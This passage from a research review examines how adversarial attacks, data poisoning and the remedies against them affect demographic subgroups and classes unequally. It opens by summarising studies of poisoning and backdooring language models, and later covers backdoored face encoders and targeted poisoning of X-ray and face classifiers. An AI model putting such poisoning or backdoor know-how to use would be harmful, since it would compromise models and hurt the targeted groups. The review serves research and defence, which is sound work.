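*PoisonForge* (2026) is the closest analogue. It tested twelve language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and confined the poisoning to a single task. Ten poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, produced the unwanted behaviour in an average of 38.8% of cases on the target task, but in only 0.47% on other tasks. Scores on standard tests of ability changed by less than a point. Every model family was vulnerable, and vulnerability had "no consistent relationship to model size". By contrast, in *Phantom Transfer* (2026), attempts to change models' attitudes to 30 public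 figures affected more of those attitudes in a model with 27 billion parameters than in models with 12 or 4 billion.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Developers usually train larger models on more data, so that number is a smaller share of a larger model's training data. Larger models therefore appear easier to backdoor when poisoning is measured as a percentage of the training data, but not when it is measured by the number of poisoned examples. The same ambiguity separates Rose and colleagues from Gupta and colleagues.

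Attacks on a task or a named person don't target a group of people, and backdoors need a trigger, while subpopulation poisoning doesn't. The pattern in *Fragile Giants* therefore remains untested at this scale. Small groups might also fare worse at this scale than in the label-flipping experiments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) suggests, without measuring it, that an attacker could more easily saturate the web text of a low-resource language, because there is less genuine text to compete with.

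### When protecting rare groups also protects the poison

Methods for helping rare groups and methods for removing poisoned training data can work against each other. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) attributes this conflict to both kinds of method singling out examples that are hard for the model. Without group labels, methods for helping rare groups often use difficulty to infer which examples belong to those groups, while many defences against poisoning delete hard or unusual examples as suspect.

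Just Train Twice, a method of the first kind, trains a preliminary model, collects the examples it gets wrong and repeats them many times in a second round of training. On the bird photographs, where waterbirds against land backgrounds are the rarest group, the method picked out 94.6% of that group and 4.8% of the common groups. It also picked out 98.2% of the poisoned examples in a subpopulation attack.

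Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no threshold on the loss can reliably keep the rare examples and leave out the poison. For example, if a model gives the right class a probability of 95% on an easy picture, a mislabelled copy has a logarithmic loss of about 3.0. A correctly labelled picture from a rare group, to which the model gives 30%, has a loss of only 1.2, so any threshold that selects the rare picture for its high loss also selects the mislabelled one.

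The damage, measured as the relative loss of accuracy on the attacked group, depends on the amount of poisoned training data. This table shows the results of a subpopulation attack on CelebA, where the models predicted whether a person is blond.

| Poisoned share of training data | Damage, ordinary training | Damage, Just Train Twice | Worst group's accuracy, ordinary training | Worst group's accuracy, Just Train Twice |
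|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 6.3% | 41.1% | 83.3% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 14.1% | 45.0% | 77.9% |
| 2% | 0.3% | 46.8% | 45.6% | 48.2% |

When 0.5% of the training data was poisoned, the method still doubled accuracy on the worst-performing group, with a modest downside. At 2%, nearly all of that benefit was gone and the attack was serious.

In a related test with a backdoor attack on the bird photographs, a larger network was much more vulnerable, but only when training repeated the poisoned examples. Under Just Train Twice, the attack succeeded 20% of the time against ResNet-18 and 71% against the larger ResNet-50, though results varied a lot between runs. When Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues stopped the method from repeating the poisoned examples, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time against either network.

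Defences against poisoning can also harm a subgroup by deleting its legitimate examples. EPIc, which deletes examples whose effect on training is unlike that of the others, stopped a backdoor attack on CelebA almost completely, but it also deleted members of the rarest group at nearly the same rate as poisoned examples. Accuracy on the worst group was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues prevented EPIc from deleting the rarest group's examples. Overall accuracy was about 94% in both cases, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the harm.

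Defences also worked unevenly in Jagielski and colleagues' experiments on UTKFace. TRIM, which repeatedly drops the examples with the highest loss, reduced the damage to one group from 48% to zero, but damage to another group rose slightly, from 24% to 26%. TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned examples in these tests. When the model has already learned the poisoned labels, the group's correctly labelled members have the higher loss, so TRIM removes them instead.

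Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues combined a poisoning defence with a method that amplifies rare training examples. A defence strict enough to stop the attack left too few rare examples for the second method to help. A more lenient defence kept enough of them, but it also let through enough poison for the second method to amplify.

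## Whether findings about image classes carry over to groups of people

Most experiments on unequal robustness compare classes such as "cat" and "car". Their results don't automatically apply to groups of people, because a decision boundary separates classes, and people of one ethnicity or sex usually fall into several classes. For example, a network that predicts age has boundaries between age bands rather than ethnic groups, so a person is easy to attack if their photograph lies close to the boundary between two age bands.

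### How the mix of classes can create a gap

Suppose an attacker can fool an age-predicting network on 60% of people aged 40 to 60 and 20% of children under 15, whatever their ethnicity. In ethnic group A, 70% of the photographs show the older people and 30% show children. In group B, the proportions are reversed. The attacker can fool the network on 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48% of group A, but only 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32% of group B. An audit by ethnicity would find a gap of 16 percentage points, even though ethnicity made no difference to anyone's risk.

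The age mix can also reverse a real difference. If A's rates were 5 points lower than B's at each age, at 55% and 15%, A's overall rate would be 43%, still 11 points above B's.

Let $s_{g,k}$ be the share of group g that belongs to class k, and $v_{g,k}$ the share of those people on whom an attack succeeds. The gap between A and B is exactly

$$\sum_k (s_{A,k} - s_{B,k})\,\bar v_k \;+\; \sum_k \bar s_k\,(v_{A,k} - v_{B,k})$$

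where a bar marks the average of the two groups' values. The sum on the left is the effect of the class mix, and the one on the right is the difference between people of the same class. They are 16 and 0 points in the original example, and 16 and −5 in the variation.

An audit therefore needs to compare ethnic groups within each class, or weight the results so that both groups have the same mix of classes. Even within a broad class, the groups can differ in age. If one group's members in the 40-to-60 band are mostly close to 60, they may lie closer to the boundary with the next band, so matching people by exact age would be safer.

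Nanda and colleagues found that faces labelled "black" were less robust in every UTKFace network, but they did not control for age, so the difference could reflect age as well as ethnicity. Dooley's 2022 thesis proposal, *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas*, includes the same audit and nevertheless gives Black people as an example of a class that may be easier to attack in many models.

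### Faces

An autoencoder avoids the problem because it has no classes. It compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. In *Adversarial Robustness of Variational Autoencoders across Intersectional Subgroups*, Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024) attacked autoencoders trained on CelebA, using 60 faces from each of four groups: young men, young women, old men and old women. They searched for the change, within an L∞ limit, that moved the code furthest, then measured how much the rebuilt face changed.

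Old women were the least robust group and the rarest. Rarity isn't the whole explanation, because women were less robust than men even though the dataset contained more of them. After an attack, the codes of some old women landed among those of young women, and the rebuilt faces looked younger. In the most robust of the three autoencoders, a separate age classifier classified 98% of the old women's original photographs as old, 90% of the rebuilt ones and 77% of those rebuilt after an attack. For old men, the figures were 100%, 100% and 97%.

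This fits the data-based view, in which a group is easy to attack because it overlaps with its neighbours. But the three autoencoders differed in only one training setting, so the result doesn't show that old women would be easy to attack in other designs.

Face detection largely avoids the problem too, because the task is to find a face and every person in the test has one. Dooley tested commercial detectors on images with simulated noise and other corruptions, and found more errors on older, masculine-presenting, darker-skinned and dimly lit people. These corruptions are not attacks, and the groups might rank differently under attack.

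The weak group can also depend on the task. Dooley compared face recognition by humans and machines and found that both were more accurate on men and on lighter-skinned people, by similar amounts. For men, this is the opposite of the detection result. The similarity between humans and machines may mean that a network's boundary isn't the only cause, but this comparison involved no attacks either.

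Two studies from 2026 report attack success by ethnicity, with very different results. *FIDA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) describes a backdoor planted in an encoder, the part of a network that turns a face into features for other models to use. A digital edit that thickens the eyebrows then makes a classifier built on those features label the face "White". The attack succeeded on 99.08% to 99.74% of faces in each of the other four UTKFace ethnicity categories.

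That gap of 0.66 points is about two images in the smallest category, which had 351 test images, but an attack this successful leaves little room for a gap between groups. A version with a fake beard succeeded on only 82% of faces, but it isn't included in the breakdown by ethnicity. A backdoor is also a poor test of boundary distance, because it trains the encoder to map any face with the trigger to the same representation. The classifier built on the backdoored encoder correctly classified only 27% of the unaltered faces labelled "Others", yet the attack worked on nearly all the faces in that category.

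Chen and colleagues raise a different concern about fairness. People who happen to have thick eyebrows, glasses or a beard could set off such a backdoor by accident, and these features are more common in some groups than in others. Their study did not measure how often such accidents happen.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested attacks that make AI models mistake one public figure for another. The attacks succeeded 62% of the time when both people were White or both were South Asian, but at most 29% of the time when either was Black. These rates suggest that Black people were harder to attack, the reverse of the UTKFace result. But the test included only three Black, three White and two South Asian celebrities, which the paper acknowledges is too few for a statistical conclusion.

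### Men and women in census records

Rivas and Frank found that attacks widened a gap between men and women, and that adversarial training prevented most of this widening. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, however, adversarial training left a wider gap between cats and cars. Rivas and Frank mainly measured the parity gap, which is the difference between the shares of men and women whom a model predicts to earn more than $50,000. The equal-opportunity gap is the same difference among people who really earn that much. The table gives both gaps in percentage points, averaged over three runs. A positive gap means the rate is higher for men.

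| Model and gap | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, parity | 19.0 | 23.9 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Logistic regression, equal opportunity | 12.2 | 14.0 | 17.3 | 16.1 |
| Neural network, parity | 18.6 | 24.2 | 18.3 | 18.9 |
| Neural network, equal opportunity | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.7 | 9.9 |

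With ordinary training, the attack widened the parity gap by 4.9 points for logistic regression and 5.6 for the neural network. Adversarial training removed 85.7% of this increase for logistic regression and 89.5% for the neural network, but hardly changed the gap on clean records.

The equal-opportunity gap was wider after adversarial training in both models, with or without an attack. The increases of about 1 to 5 points are no larger than the typical variation between runs, so they may be due to chance. But Rivas and Frank cite a 2021 study of the same dataset in which adversarial training increased a related measure of unfairness.

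Neither gap directly measures who is easier to attack, but an identity that Rivas and Frank prove allows an inference:

$$\text{parity gap} = p_m E + (1 - p_m)F + (p_m - p_w)(T_w - F_w)$$

Here $p_m$ and $p_w$ are the shares of men and women with high incomes, and E is the equal-opportunity gap. F is the gap in false positive rates, meaning how much more often the model wrongly predicts a high income for low-earning men than for low-earning women. $T_w$ and $F_w$ are the rates at which it predicts a high income for high-earning and low-earning women.

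An attack makes the model less accurate, so $T_w - F_w$ falls. Since men in this dataset are more likely than women to have high incomes, this drop alone would shrink the parity gap. But the gap grew, while E changed by less than 2 points, so F must have risen by at least 4.9 points for logistic regression and 5.6 for the neural network. This means the attack pushed more low-earning men than low-earning women over the boundary into "high income".

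This difference is within one class, so the mix of classes can't explain it. The mix of people within that class still could, if low-earning men more often have incomes or jobs close to those of high earners.

The identity also shows why tightening the parity budget can backfire. The budget limits the parity gap, which is the difference between the average probabilities of a high income that the model gives to men and to women. The last term is positive for any model that does better than chance on women, so closing the gap completely requires E or F to be negative.

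Suppose 30 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women have high incomes. A perfect classifier has an equal-opportunity gap of zero but a parity gap of 20 points. A classifier could reduce the parity gap to zero by predicting high incomes for 20 of the 30 high-earning men, all 10 high-earning women and 10 low-earning women. It would then be right about only 67% of high-earning men, compared with 100% of high-earning women.

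Similarly, as Rivas and Frank tightened the budget in their experiment, the equal-opportunity gap under attack went from +9.8 to −19.9 points for logistic regression and from +1.8 to −22.5 for the neural network. The budget at which the gap changed sign varied between runs. In the middle of the budget range, the parity gap fell mostly because the models predicted high incomes for fewer men, while high-income predictions for women rose only slightly.

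The data and models differ from those in the cat and car experiment in ways that could matter. Men and women appear in both income classes, and the attacker could change only six numerical entries, such as age and weekly working hours. The adversarial training was also mild. It moved each entry by at most a tenth of a standard deviation and lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, by at most 2.4 points. Xu and colleagues' network became 23.5 points less accurate on cats, so its boundary probably moved much more.

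The choice of measure explains part of the contrast. Rivas and Frank's 85.7% and 89.5% refer to how much a gap grows when an attack begins. In Xu and colleagues' ordinary network, the error gap between cats and cars shrank from 9.5 points on clean images to zero under attack, because the attack succeeded on every image. After adversarial training, the gap grew from 28.7 points on clean images to 48.4 under attack. By this measure, adversarial training made the gap grow under attack instead of shrink, but only because the attack on the ordinary network was so strong. The attack on the ordinary income models overturned just 14% and 19% of correct predictions, so the gap had room to grow.

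### Speech

Speech commands are a useful test because men and women can record the same list of commands, which gives both groups the same mix of classes. Richards, Raff and Matuszek (2023) chose such tasks for this reason in *Measuring Equality in Machine Learning Security Defenses*, and found that adversarial training protected speakers unequally across gender, accent and age, with no simple pattern.

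Richards and colleagues also measured a harm that tests on image classes usually miss. Defences that reject inputs resembling attacks may reject ordinary commands from some groups more often than from others. Randomized smoothing rejected ordinary commands more evenly across groups than neural rejection, another such defence. This is compatible with Mohapatra and colleagues' finding that smoothing hurts some image classes, because Richards and colleagues compared two defences with each other and looked at different groups.

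Results for men and women vary between datasets. *Speech Robust Bench* (2024) found that attacks on Whisper, a speech recognition model, raised its errors more for women than for men on one dataset. But across models and types of disturbance, performance was better for men on some datasets and for women on others. *A Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks against Speech Emotion Recognition Models* (2024) found that in two of three datasets, the sex with the higher clean accuracy was easier to attack. So, as with image classes, clean accuracy does not reliably predict robustness for groups of people.

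Which accent group an attack harms more can depend on how the harm is measured. Parekh (2026), in *ACES*, attacked a speech recognition model with 100 recordings in each of seven accents. The error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words, rose from 19.4% to 28.4% for US speakers and from 40.7% to 56.7% for Indian speakers. The increase was larger for Indian speakers in percentage points (16.0 compared with 9.0), but larger for US speakers relative to each group's starting error rate (46% compared with 39%). As a rough share of the words the model had recognised correctly, which is the measure closest to robustness bias, the loss was about 27% for Indian speakers and 11% for US speakers.

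Parekh also tried an attack that favoured changes along the directions in the model's internal features that best distinguish accents. The gap between the best and worst accents was 31.8 points under this attack, compared with 29.7 under the general attack and 21.3 without an attack. Yet all seven accents had lower error rates than under the general attack. The gap was wider mainly because this attack raised the error rate for US speakers less, so a wider gap doesn't necessarily mean the weaker group was worse off. The study also didn't control for recording conditions, which may differ between accents.

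### Attacks aimed at a chosen group

If an attacker tries to cause as many errors as possible, any difference between groups is a side effect and may show which group is closer to the boundary, but if the attacker chose a group to harm, the difference mainly shows that the attack worked.

Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Demographic Fairness in Face Attribute Recognition*, created such gaps in models that started out nearly fair. To harm smiling men, for instance, the attacker alters training photographs of them so that the network's internal features for these photographs resemble those for women, but keeps the correct labels. Retraining on the altered photographs moves the boundary towards unaltered photographs of smiling men. Poisoning 5% of the training data raised the parity gap between men and women from 0.9 to 50.8 points in a network that judged attractiveness,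 but only from 1.8 to 15.5 points in a network of the same design that detected smiles.

Zeng and colleagues chose balanced data for both training and testing, but the models were still vulnerable, so a small gap before an attack does not protect against this kind of poisoning. However, the researchers assumed a powerful attacker who knew the model and how its owner would train it.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) targeted patients by age and sex. They changed the labels of some chest X-rays in one group from "pneumonia" to "no finding", trained a network on the altered data, and measured how often it missed pneumonia in each group. This miss rate counts only patients who have pneumonia, so a different mix of ill and healthy patients can't cause a gap between groups, though a different mix of mild and severe cases could.

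The vulnerability score is higher the faster a group's rate of missed cases diverges from the overall rate as the attacker changes more labels. It was 3.9 for women and 3.6 for men. Among the age groups, it was highest for patients up to 20 (3.9) and lowest for those aged 40 to 60 (0.9). But a large group also shifts the overall rate, so its score can understate its vulnerability.

The attacks also harmed patients similar to those targeted. An attack on patients aged 60 to 80 gave them a score of 2.5 and raised the score of those aged 40 to 60 to 1.7. An attack on female patients aged up to 20 barely affected them (−0.2) but harmed males of the same age (2.0). The model may have had trouble telling young patients' sex from an X-ray, which would fit Jones and colleagues' finding that mislabelling harms a group more when its members can be identified from the images. Small numbers of young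 patients could also explain this result.

No study appears to have compared how easily evasion attacks fool a medical imaging model on different groups of patients. None of the studies of faces, income, speech or X-rays documents a real attack that harmed one group more than others. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that attacks like theirs are feasible in practice, for example through biased software that labels images automatically. If a medical dataset doesn't record patients' age and sex, nobody can check each group for the damage.

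## What attempts to close the gap reveal about its cause

Attempts to close the robustness gap between subgroups also provide evidence about its cause. If retraining on the same images narrows the gap, the data alone did not determine its size. If narrowing it always makes the more robust subgroups easier to attack, then either the data or the boundaries the network can form limit what training can achieve.

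In Xu and colleagues' model, a single threshold separates two bell-curve classes, so lowering one class's robust error always raises the other's. With an attack budget of 0.5, counting every error on the spread-out class B twice moves the threshold with the lowest average robust error to the point where both classes have equal robust errors. This lowers B's robust error by 5.6 points and raises the compact class A's by 8.1. A deep network has far more freedom in where it places its boundaries, so if a remedy helps its weak classes without hurting the rest, the original training fell short of what the data and the network allow.

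### A penalty on unequal distances

The most direct remedy adds the gap itself to the training objective. Nanda and colleagues minimise

$$L_{\text{all}} + \alpha\,RB(P, \tau)$$

where $L_{\text{all}}$ is the ordinary loss, α is the strength of the penalty and RB is their measure of robustness bias, the gap between group P and everyone else in the share of correctly classified images that are safe at budget τ. Running a full attack on every image at every training step would be slow, so they estimate the distance as $|f(x)| / \|\nabla f(x)\|$, the length of DeepFool's first step.

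They tested the penalty on CIFAR-10 and on UTKFace divided by ethnicity, with three networks for each. In a small CIFAR-10 network, the distribution of cats' distances to the decision boundary moved closer to that of the other classes, and they report the same trend across networks and datasets. Like Tran and colleagues' bounded loss, the penalty changes only the training objective, so the data alone can't have determined the original gap.

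It is harder to tell which groups became worse off, because the results are plots of distances, without average or worst-group error rates. Suppose 50% of cats and 80% of other images are safe at τ. The penalty falls to zero if cats rise to 80%, but also if everything else drops to 50%. The network could even reduce the penalty by misclassifying more cats. If it classifies 90 of 100 cats correctly and 45 of those are safe, the safe share of correctly classified cats is 50%. If it then misclassifies 30 of the unsafe cats near the boundary, that share rises to 75%, although no cat has become safer. The ordinary loss discourages these errors, but how strongly depends on α.

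The formula as written also can't guide gradient-based training, because a count of safe images doesn't change when the network's parameters change by a tiny amount. Any working version needs a smooth substitute for the count.

### Reweighting the weak classes and widening their margins

Fair Robust Learning, the remedy that Xu and colleagues propose, starts from an adversarially trained network and sets limits on how far any class may fall behind. For each class i, the clean error and the boundary error may exceed their averages by at most a tolerance c, usually 5 or 7 points. The trainer repeats three steps:

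1. Measure every class's clean and boundary errors on 300 held-out images per class.
2. Raise the weight $\phi_i$ of any error that breaks its limit, in proportion to the excess: $\phi_i \leftarrow \phi_i + 0.05\,(R_i - R_{\text{average}} - c)$.
3. Train the network further with the new weights.

A second version adjusts the size of the attack used in training instead of the weight on boundary error. It multiplies the attack size for class i by $\exp[a(R_{\text{bdy},i} - c)]$, where a sets the speed of adjustment, and caps the size at 16/255. The table shows the results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, with a tolerance of 5 points and a PGD attack of size 8/255. The worst class can differ from column to column.

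| Training | Clean error, average | Clean error, worst class | Boundary error, worst class | Robust error, average | Robust error, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 15.5% | 33.8% | 55.9% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| New weights | 16.0% | 22.5% | 54.2% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| New budgets | 16.9% | 24.9% | 50.6% | 51.9% | 75.5% |
| Both | 17.0% | 26.8% | 44.5% | 52.7% | 69.5% |

Reweighting the classes cut the worst-class clean error by a third but barely reduced the worst-class boundary error. To find out why, Xu and colleagues raised the weight on boundary error for deer alone, to as much as 4.5 times that of the other classes. This mostly replaced boundary errors on deer with clean errors. Allowing larger perturbations of deer images during training reduced the boundary error without raising the clean error.

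With both changes, the worst class's robust error fell by 13.2 points and the average robust error fell by 3.7. On SVHN, the average clean error also fell, from 9.4% to 7.7%. These results don't look like the pure trade-off in the two-class model, but part of the average gain may come from training against larger attacks. As printed, the budget formula compares a class's boundary error with the tolerance rather than with the average, so it would enlarge the budget for every class, including the strong ones.

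### Stopping the attack at the boundary

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) offer a different diagnosis in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*. Some classes take fewer attack steps to fool, and attacks on all classes tend to produce the same few wrong answers. They argue that a full-strength attack pushes easily fooled images so far past the boundary that the network can't learn from them.

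Their method attacks each training image in steps of 2/255 and stops as soon as the network's answer changes. If that happens on the third step, the method keeps the image after two steps, $x_c$, which the network still gets right, and the image after three, $x_a$, which it gets wrong. The loss is

$$L(x_c, y) + \beta\,\text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x_a)\big) + \alpha\big[\text{KL}(u\,\|\,p(x_c)) + \text{KL}(u\,\|\,p(x_a))\big]$$

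where p(x) is the network's set of class probabilities, u gives every class the same probability, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first two terms ask for a correct answer on the near side of the boundary and a similar answer on the far side. The bracketed terms discourage the network from favouring particular classes near the boundary.

Fair Robust Learning gives weak classes larger attacks in training, while this method gives easily fooled images smaller ones. If both help, the size of the attack on weak classes can't fully explain the gap.

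Sun and colleagues report gains of 5–10% in worst-class accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and a PGD attack of 8/255, their method reduced the worst class's robust error from 81.2% to 70.3% compared with adversarial training, and the average robust error from 52.9% to 44.5%. The worst class improved by only about 4 points on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet.

Keeping the bracketed terms but going back to clean images and full-length attacks in the first two raised the worst robust error from 70.3% to 77.7% and the worst clean error from 25.9% to 40.8%. This is good evidence that attacking every image at full strength is part of what hurts the weak classes.

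They also say that Fair Robust Learning gains by weakening the strong classes, and their per-class plots show those classes losing accuracy. In their tests, it raised average clean error by 1.4 to 1.7 points. Their claim that it also lowers average robustness is less well supported. Average robust error rose by 0.7 points with the 5-point tolerance but fell by 1.6 points with the 7-point tolerance, although their text describes the second change as a rise.

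### Sharper labels for the weak classes

A more recent method changes the label for each training image. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses distillation, in which a student network learns to match the probabilities given by a larger teacher network. These probabilities, called soft labels, might be 88% cat and 12% dog for an image that would otherwise be labelled "cat".

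They control the softness with a temperature applied to the teacher's scores. If "cat" leads "dog" by 2 points and there are no other classes, the label is 88% cat at a temperature of 1, 98% at 0.5 and 60% at 5. A sharper label pushes the student harder. After each pass through the data, the trainer updates the temperature of class k:

$$T_k \leftarrow T_k - 0.1\,\frac{R_k - \bar R}{\max_j |R_j - \bar R|}$$

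Here $R_k$ is the student's loss on attacked images of class k, and $\bar R$ is the average over classes. Classes with an above-average loss get sharper labels and the others get softer ones. Clean images have a separate set of temperatures, updated in the same way.

A simpler experiment without a teacher shows that the accuracy weak classes gain can come mostly from the other classes. Zhao and colleagues first took 20% of the probability away from the correct class in every label and spread it over the others. They then changed this to 5% for hard classes and 35% for easy ones. Accuracy under attack on the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while the average over all ten rose only from 52.1% to 52.4%. Since the classes are equally large, the other eight must have lost about 1.4 points each on average.

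### Who pays when every method faces the same attack

Zhao and colleagues also compared the main remedies under the same conditions: CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, a budget of 8/255 and AutoAttack, a combination of four strong attacks. They included three more remedies. Worst-class training keeps shifting weight to whichever class is doing worst. Class-calibrated training adapts the attack settings to each class and changes how it averages the network's parameters over time. Distance-aware training sets weights and budgets so that some classes gain robustness while similar classes lose it.

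| Training method | Robust error, average | Robust error, worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 53.6% | 83.2% |
| TRADES | 51.8% | 74.1% |
| Fair Robust Learning | 53.5% | 71.9% |
| Balance Adversarial Training | 51.8% | 79.3% |
| Worst-class training | 54.0% | 70.5% |
| Class-calibrated training | 49.6% | 73.3% |
| Distance-aware training | 52.0% | 71.0% |
| Distillation, one temperature | 48.8% | 74.5% |
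| Distillation, class temperatures | 49.8% | 69.0% |
| The same, with class weights and budgets | 50.8% | 65.0% |

Balance Adversarial Training did worse on the weakest class than TRADES, the method it builds on, though it had the lowest clean error of any robust method (13.3%). AutoAttack's greater strength doesn't fully explain this, because results also conflicted when Sun and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both ran a 20-step PGD attack on the same type of network. Sun and colleagues found that Balance Adversarial Training had a lower worst-class error than Fair Robust Learning (70.3% against 80.6%), while Zhao and colleagues found that it had a higher one (77.3% against 68.3%). Training details, including which saved version of the network the researchers tested, evidently matter as much as the choice of remedy.

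Small differences in the table mean little. With 1,000 test images per class, a worst-class figure near 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, not counting variation between training runs.

The table can still show when the other classes must have paid. If the average robust error over ten equal classes rises by a points and the worst class's error falls by w, the class that used to be worst improved by at least w. The other nine therefore got worse, on average, by at least

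$$\frac{10a + w}{9}$$

Compared with TRADES, the nine classes other than the worst lost at least 2.1 points under Fair Robust Learning, 2.8 under worst-class training and 0.5 under distance-aware training. When distillation gave each class its own temperature, they lost at least 1.7 points compared with distillation at one temperature. Adding class weights and budgets increased the loss to at least 3.4 points. Class-calibrated training improved the average so much that the other nine classes, taken together, may have gained, but it helped the worst class by only 0.8 points.

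How much the other classes lose may depend on the network. With class temperatures, the other nine classes lose at least 2.9 points in MobileNet-v2, a smaller design, instead of 1.7. These are minimum losses, so the comparison is only weak evidence that a more limited network is less able to help all classes at once.

Some of the trade-off may also come from overfitting. Zhao and colleagues found that, in every class, methods that adjust weights and budgets left a larger difference between training and test loss than their label-based method did. Equalising the classes on the training images may therefore leave them unequal on new ones. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) addresses this using the confusion matrix, a table of how often a network mistakes each class for every other class. It penalises the matrix's spectral norm, a measure of its overall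 size that is large when errors are concentrated, and reports better worst-class robustness even in networks that were already strongly trained.

### Removing the strong classes

When Sun and colleagues retrained on CIFAR-10 without four of the classes that had done well, the worst class's robust error barely changed, from 81.2% with all ten classes to 80.5%. We would expect a larger drop if training sacrificed classes like cats to do better on classes like cars. When they instead removed four weak classes, the worst robust error among the remaining six was 49.3%.

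The second result is partly true by definition, because deleting the worst classes always improves the worst score. The first is more informative because it suggests that the strong classes were not using up capacity the weak ones needed, and that the weak classes are hard because of each other. That supports the data-based view, in which cats are hard because dogs and deer are nearby. It also fits a version of the objective-based view in which training trades errors between similar classes. This evidence is limited, though, because removing four classes also removed 40% of the training images, which could have cancelled out any benefit.

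### Must a more robust network be less fair?

Ma, Wang and Liu (2022) argue in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* that average robustness and equal robustness conflict. They trained networks against perturbations of 4/255 to 16/255 and tested them with attacks at least as large. As the training perturbations grew, average accuracy under attack rose, but it also varied more between classes.

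Their best evidence comes from individual classes. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, under a single-step attack of 16/255, raising the training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 had these effects on accuracy:

| Class | Budget of 4/255 | Budget of 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| Deer | 17.5% | 13.7% |
| Horse | 39.9% | 51.4% |
| Ship | 34.2% | 62.4% |
| Average of all ten | 28.9% | 41.3% |

Cats and deer didn't just fall behind; they got worse in absolute terms.

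The variance is weaker evidence. Under a 20-step PGD attack of the same size, the ResNet-50 trained with the smallest budget had an average accuracy of 3.3%, so accuracy could hardly differ between its classes. As the training budget rose, the standard deviation between classes grew from 2.6 to 12.4 points but fell as a fraction of the average, from 0.79 to 0.52. Under the single-step attack, it rose in points and also as a fraction of the average, from 0.39 to 0.48.

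Ma and colleagues also prove that the variance rises with the training budget for a linear classifier and two bell-curve classes. When the classes have the same spread, the difference between them, in standard deviations from the boundary, is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\mu_A + \mu_B - 2\epsilon}$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the distances of the two class means from zero. Attacks in training bring the means closer together, so the same advantage for one class moves the boundary further. With both distances at 2, raising ε from 0 to 0.5 increases the difference by a third.

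This describes what happens when only the budget increases. A different objective can improve both quantities. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, TRADES had a lower average robust error than adversarial training and a worst-class error 9 points lower, with the same data and network. Distillation with class temperatures beat TRADES on both measures, although it also learned from a larger teacher network. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) similarly reports gains in both the five easier and the five harder classes of CIFAR-10.

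However, the conflict returns when researchers start from a good method and try only to even out robustness across classes. When Zhao and colleagues made additions to such a method, the worst class improved, but the average robust error rose from 48.8% to 49.8% and then 50.8%. They conclude that the trade-off persists.

To narrow the gap, Ma and colleagues add λ times the variance of the classes' losses under attack to the training objective. For ResNet-18 with a training budget of 16/255, this slightly reduced the standard deviation of accuracy between classes under PGD, from 11.3 to 10.3 points, while average accuracy rose from 22.5% to 22.8%.

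### When the weak classes are rare

CIFAR-10 has equally large classes, but many real datasets have a few common classes and a long tail of rare ones. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, use larger training attacks for rare classes to push the boundary away from them. If $K_y$ is how many times more common the largest class is than class y, and $P(y)$ is class y's share of the data, its training budget is

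$$\epsilon_y = (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon + \alpha\,\epsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{\ln K_y}}{\sum_{y'} P(y')\sqrt{\ln K_{y'}}}$$

With α = 0.1, ε = 8/255 and two classes that make up 90% and 10% of the data, the common class gets a budget of 7.2/255 and the rare one 15.2/255. The average over all training images stays at 8/255. The method also increases the budgets gradually from zero early in training to keep the attacked images from changing too abruptly.

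The formula comes from a two-class model with bell curves of equal spread. With one feature, means of −η and η, standard deviations of 1 and one class K times as common as the other, training puts the boundary exactly halfway between the means if the budgets satisfy

$$(\eta - \epsilon_{\text{rare}})^2 = (\eta - \epsilon_{\text{common}})^2 - 2\ln K$$

With η = 3, K = 10 and a budget of 0.5 for both classes, the robust error is about 2.1% for the rare class and 0.2% for the common one. Raising the rare class's training budget to 1.72 gives both classes an error of 0.6%. The average error falls if both classes count equally, but rises if every image does, because most images belong to the common class. If the score gives each class equal weight, it is therefore easier to help a rare class without worsening the average than to do the same for a class like "cat".

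If the means are closer together, at η = 2, the right-hand side is negative even when the common class's budget is zero, so no choice of budgets can balance the classes this way. Training can make up for a class's rarity only if the data separates the classes well enough.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class was 50 times as common as the smallest. They added it to six existing training methods in a wide 28-layer network, and it raised accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over all classes, by 0.1 to 2.9 points. On a long-tailed CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy under PGD for the rarest 80% of classes from 13.3% to 16.3% when added to standard adversarial training, and from 18.8% to 23.3% when added to a stronger method already designed for rare classes.

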